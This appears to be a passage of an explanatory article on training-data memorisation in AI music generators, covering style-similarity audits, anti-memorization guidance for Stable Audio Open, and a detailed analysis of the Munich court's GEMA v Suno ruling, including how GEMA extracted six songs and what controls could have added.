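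The comparison of MixAudio with ACE-Step 1.5 used MERT embeddings to measure style. The results are for MoisesDB, a set of recordings that MixAudio was not trained on.

| System | Own prompt | Unrelated prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixAudio | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

On the usual score, ACE-Step follows its prompts more closely than MixAudio does. But ACE-Step's outputs also resemble prompts that weren't used to generate them. Subtracting that resemblance from the score puts MixAudio ahead, as it was on all four data sets. Kim and colleagues conclude that ACE-Step's outputs resemble one another.

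A model that always returned the same sound would get a difference of about zero, so the check detects that kind of collapse. It would not detect a model that gave a different sound for each prompt but the same sound whenever a prompt was repeated. Detecting that requires several outputs from one prompt.

The researchers also swapped MixAudio's prompt and context. When they changed the prompt, the timbre of the output followed the new recording, and its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64. When they changed the context, the harmony followed the new context and the timbre hardly changed.

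### Do text prompts produce average music?

Kim and colleagues do without text because many pieces of music fit one description. They argue that text-conditioned outputs therefore tend toward the average of those pieces, while a recording specifies the sound. They did not test this claim.

The music generators discussed here draw samples instead of returning a conditional mean, so they do not literally average their training recordings. When Google's researchers gave MusicLM the same text repeatedly, the melodies and rhythms varied widely. OpenAI's researchers reported different moods and melodies when Jukebox sang the same lyrics several times in the style of the same artist. Both groups judged the variety by ear and did not compare it with a human baseline.

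A weaker version of the claim, that a vague prompt leads to typical music rather than the full range of music that fits it, is plausible. Vohra and colleagues noticed that ACE-Step's songs varied less in style when it received no description. A model that sampled faithfully should produce more varied songs with less description. Guidance, which music generators commonly use, may contribute to the loss of variety.

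In YuE's listening tests, people preferred the music more often when the model received a reference recording. This fits the idea that a recording gives a model more information than text does, but it doesn't show that the text-only music was average. A direct test would be to generate many pieces from one description and compare their variety with that of real recordings matching the description.

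### Steering generation away from copies

Developers can try to prevent copying during training. Modrzejewski and colleagues mention beat-synchronous mixup, which trains a model on blends of recordings with aligned beats. For models that are already trained, Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025) tested a different approach on Stable Audio Open in *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models through Anti-Memorization Guidance*.

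At each denoising step, the researchers' program predicts the finished clip and finds the training clip with the closest CLAP embedding. If the similarity exceeds a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, the program can weaken the influence of the user's prompt, push the output away from the similar clip's caption, or push it away from the clip itself. The researchers chose 60 training clips from the densest parts of a 6,000-clip sample, where they expected the most copying, and used their captions as prompts.

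| Correction | Similarity to training clips | Match to prompt | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.32 | 4.27 |
| Weaker prompt | 0.69 | 0.32 | 4.15 |
| Away from the caption | 0.64 | 0.27 | 3.94 |
| Away from the clip | 0.41 | 0.20 | 3.55 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.14 | 2.57 |

The full method cuts the score for how well the output fits the prompt by more than half. The paper acknowledges a trade-off in its discussion of results, but its abstract describes the method as not compromising that fit. Nearly all of the reduction in similarity comes from pushing the output away from the clip. The other two corrections lower the similarity by another 0.01 and the match to the prompt by another 0.06, so a developer would do better to leave them out.

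The effect on sound quality is unclear. The Fréchet distance improved, a related measure called the Kernel Audio Distance got slightly worse (from 17.20 to 18.27), and no one ran a listening test. Messina and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected outputs were repetitive, so adding variety brought them closer to the reference set.

It is also unclear how much copying the method prevented. It uses CLAP both to steer the generation and to measure the result, so the CLAP score was likely to improve. Similarity measured by MERT fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. For one recording, the uncorrected output matched the original almost moment by moment, but for most examples the evidence is a high similarity score, and the audit by Stable Audio Open's developers had found no copies among outputs with such scores. Part of the lost prompt match may come directly from the method, because the training clip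 fits its caption, so moving the output away from the clip also moves it away from the caption.

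## GEMA v Suno: how a court decided that songs had been copied

The audits of music generators start from an output and search the training set for something similar. In *GEMA v Suno*, the rights holders instead started with six songs known to be in the training data and tried to get the generator to reproduce them. On 31 July, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled in case 42 O 763/25 that they had succeeded, and that Suno's models had memorised all six.

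GEMA, the German collecting society, licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers. Suno is an American company whose program generates complete songs with vocals from a text prompt. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of the program, which combine a transformer with a diffusion model. The songs at issue were "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". Suno did not dispute that it had taken recordings of these songs from YouTube and trained on them.

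The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works without permission, rejected its defences under German and American copyright law, and held it liable for damages. The first-instance ruling was not yet final when Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* summarised it in August 2026.

### How GEMA got the songs out

GEMA's employees and lawyers entered the original lyrics of each song, its title and a style. For "Forever Young" the style was "80s, Synth pop, male voices". The prompts included no melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA entered each song's prompt repeatedly, 338 times in all for the six songs, and submitted one output per song to the court.

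GEMA's claims covered only the music, so the lyrics in the outputs, which GEMA had typed in, did not count as copying. The judges listened to all the recordings in court and compared the notes using transcriptions by experts for both sides. The two sides' transcriptions differed in only a few places.

| Song | Attempts | Closest match in the submitted output | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
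| Atemlos durch die Nacht | 176 | Chorus melody almost identical, same key and tempo | Some notes of the verse, no introduction |
| Big in Japan | 124 | Verse melody almost note for note | Simpler synthesiser riffs, some chords |
| Daddy Cool | 14 | Chorus melody, nearly the same tempo | Some verse notes, bass and string parts |
| Forever Young | 12 | Verse melody, apart from one note | Beat twice as fast, no closing trumpet solo |
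| Rasputin | 8 | Rhythm of the verse and chorus | Chorus in another key, with a partly different melody |
| Mambo No. 5 (chorus) | 4 | Most of the melody, bass alternating between two notes | Some notes a semitone lower |

### Suno's explanation

Suno argued that its model's weights hold patterns and general features learned from the training data, not the songs themselves. It said the weights are too small to store even 1% of that data, and asked why they would then contain these six songs.

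The argument about space is weak. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and 1% of one million would be 10,000 songs. A composition also takes up far less space than a recording, because it leaves out the sound of the voices and instruments. The court called the argument irrelevant, since GEMA had not claimed that the model stored everything. Similarly, the 109 images that Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were less than a millionth of its training set.

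Suno's argument about the prompts is more serious. It said that the number of syllables, their stress and the sound of the words shape a song's rhythm and the rise and fall of its melody. A prompt with full lyrics and a style would therefore narrow the range of possible songs so much that the output could resemble the original even if the model had not stored it. Suno also objected that GEMA had made hundreds of targeted attempts, which is not how people normally use the program.

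GEMA replied that lyrics influence only which syllables the singer stresses. It also pointed out that the network always computes the same probabilities from the same input, and that randomness comes in only when the program samples from them. On this view, the music must come from the trained weights.

Another of Suno's submissions narrows the disagreement. Suno explained that training data can contain several versions of a song, which strengthens the links the model learns between the song's title or lyrics and its key and rhythm. It said that if someone enters lyrics that are rare in the training data, the output will have similar musical features. The court cited this passage when it explained how memorisation arises. If the link between particular lyrics and a tune is strong enough for the model to reproduce the tune, the model has memorised the tune in the sense used here, even if its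 weights also hold general patterns.

### Why the court ruled out coincidence

The court inferred memorisation from three facts: the songs were in the training data, they were recognisable in the outputs, and the prompts did not specify the music. Most of its reasoning concerns the prompts. The judges accepted that lyrics affect how syllables fall on the beat, but found that they do not determine the notes, the intervals between them, the chords or the tempo. The same words could become a slow ballad or a fast dance song. Naming a style such as "disco" or "pop" also leaves many possibilities open.

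The court found that repeating a prompt did not steer the model either. Each attempt started from the same input and weights, so the 176th had the same range of possible outputs as the first. A user who corrects the model after each attempt does give it new information.

With the prompts ruled out as the cause, the court held that the matches were too long and complex to be accidental. It noted that Suno had not attributed them to chance or offered any other plausible explanation for the outputs.

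The judges also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues. According to the judgment, the study gave Suno's model nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound, rhyme and rhythm of real ones, and the model often produced music close to the original song. This partly supports Suno, because it suggests that the sound of the words guides the music. But a pattern of syllables contains no pitches, so if the model reproduces the original tune, it must have learned that tune in training.

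The evidence is stronger for some of the six songs than for others. Under Suno's explanation, the rhythms should match, but the pitches could largely differ. In "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", the verse melodies match almost note for note, which is hard to explain this way. In "Rasputin", the rhythm is identical, but the chorus melody only partly overlaps with the original. The verse also resembles a Turkish folk song, so some of the similarity could have come from elsewhere. The evidence for "Daddy Cool" falls between these cases, and the court described its resemblance more cautiously than that of the other songs.

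The court also counted the matching order of verse, pre-chorus and chorus as evidence of copying. This is weaker evidence than a matching melody because the lyrics already come in that order.

### What choosing the clearest outputs changes

GEMA said it had received other infringing outputs for the six songs and had submitted the clearest example for each. Choosing the best of many attempts makes a coincidental match more likely, but how much this matters depends on its length.

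Suno returns two recordings for each prompt, so the 176 attempts at "Atemlos" should have produced 352. Suppose the lyrics and the style left only two equally likely pitches for each note, an assumption that favours Suno. A recording would then match a 32-note tune completely by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. The chance of at least one complete match among 352 recordings is about one in 12 million. Allowing up to four wrong notes raises it to about one in 300.

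A phrase of only eight notes, however, has a one in 256 chance of matching in each recording, so the chance that at least one of the 352 recordings matches is about three in four. Selection could therefore explain a similar phrase but not a whole song. For "Atemlos", the court found close matches in the verse, the chorus and the sections between them. The chorus of "Mambo No. 5" is short and repetitive, which makes a chance match more likely, but GEMA made only four attempts at it.

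The number of attempts doesn't weaken the finding of memorisation much. If the model produced "Atemlos" only once in 352 recordings, a user would rarely hear it, but that would still be far more often than chance could explain. Even one output is strong evidence because a model that had not learned the tune would give it a far lower probability. The court also said that one output per song was enough, but its reason was that the core of the model is deterministic. That is not quite right, since a deterministic network can assign some probability to almost any tune.

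Because GEMA selected the outputs, they cannot be used to estimate how often the model copies. The 176 attempts at "Atemlos" and the four at "Mambo No. 5" do not show that "Mambo No. 5" is easier to extract, because nobody knows how many attempts succeeded or why GEMA stopped when it did. GEMA also selected the songs, and more than nine in ten of its 3,779 prompts concerned other works. In GEMA's press release *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its general counsel, Kai Welp, said that AI systems store "significant quantities of almost complete works", but six selected outputs cannot support a claim about quantity.

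GEMA lost part of its case because of this gap. One of its claims required the public to be able to call up the songs whenever they chose. Suno disputed that there were other infringing outputs, and GEMA did not submit any. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that users cannot call up a song at will if it may take 176 attempts. It accepted a broader claim about communicating the songs to the public, for which even one success in 176 attempts was enough.

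The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, who writes the blog TechnoLlama, argues that courts should be suspicious of evidence obtained with such prompts, because few people would use Suno to hear "Rasputin". He suspects that many AI cover versions come from users who upload a recording instead. This is a good reason not to treat the outputs as typical of what users receive, but an unusual prompt can still show what a model has memorised. Guadamuz accepts the ruling on copying if the outputs are as similar as the court found. Morrison Foerster expects any appeal to focus partly on the finding that the prompts were simple and open-ended.

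### What a control would add

The court decided by argument that lyrics and a style cannot bring back a melody. GEMA could have tested this by entering the lyrics, titles and styles of songs that Suno could not have trained on. Unpublished songs would be the safest choice, and GEMA represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers who could supply them. For a fair comparison, it would need to:

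1. choose songs in the same styles, with melodies about as conventional as those of the six;
2. make the same number of attempts for each song;
3. pick the closest output each time, as it did for the six;
4. have listeners rate every output against its original without knowing which songs were in the training data.

If the lyrics alone produced the resemblance, the outputs for the unpublished songs would be about as close to their originals as the outputs for the six songs were to theirs. If the outputs for the six were much closer, the difference would have to come from training. In Kim and colleagues' audit, the tracks that MixAudio had not been trained on served a similar purpose.

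The control would matter most for "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", where it would show how much of the rhythmic similarity comes from the lyrics alone. For "Forever Young" it would probably only confirm what the notes already suggest, since it is hard to see how lyrics alone could lead a model to a long melody that differs from the original by one note.

Blind ratings would also correct for bias in how the judges heard the songs. They knew which song each output was supposed to copy, and both versions had the same lyrics, which makes songs sound more alike. The transcriptions reduce this problem because they can be compared without the lyrics, but the court also relied on its own impression to decide which differences a listener would notice.

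A more direct test would use the model's own probabilities. The judgment mentions that researchers can measure how certain a model is when it reproduces a passage, since it tends to be more certain about passages it has memorised. Someone with access to Suno's weights could give the model the lyrics of "Forever Young" and compare the probability of the original melody with that of other melodies that fit the words equally well. If the original were much more probable, and unpublished songs showed no such gap, that would be strong evidence of memorisation, and the test wouldn't require anyone to select an output.

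Suno asked for a court-appointed expert to examine whether the model had stored the songs. The court refused, partly because it considered some of the question legal and partly because Suno had not adequately addressed the research that GEMA had submitted. An independent expert could have run these tests, so the refusal left the court with less technical evidence than it could have had. But Suno had the weights all along, and the court found that Suno's own expert report contained no facts to support the company's position.

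### The earlier ruling on lyrics

In November 2025 the same court had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to GEMA, the court found that OpenAI was storing and reproducing song lyrics without a licence. OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending on the day of the Suno ruling, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German music-news report. Guadamuz considers the Suno ruling better argued than the OpenAI one but finds that it takes the same approach to memorisation, inferring what the model contains from what it produces.

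That inference is easier to make for lyrics, because a long run of identical words is very unlikely to arise by chance and nobody has to decide which differences matter, as the judges had to for the tunes. The prompts in the Suno case could not have tested whether the model had memorised lyrics, because GEMA typed in the full text and the model could have repeated it without having memorised it.
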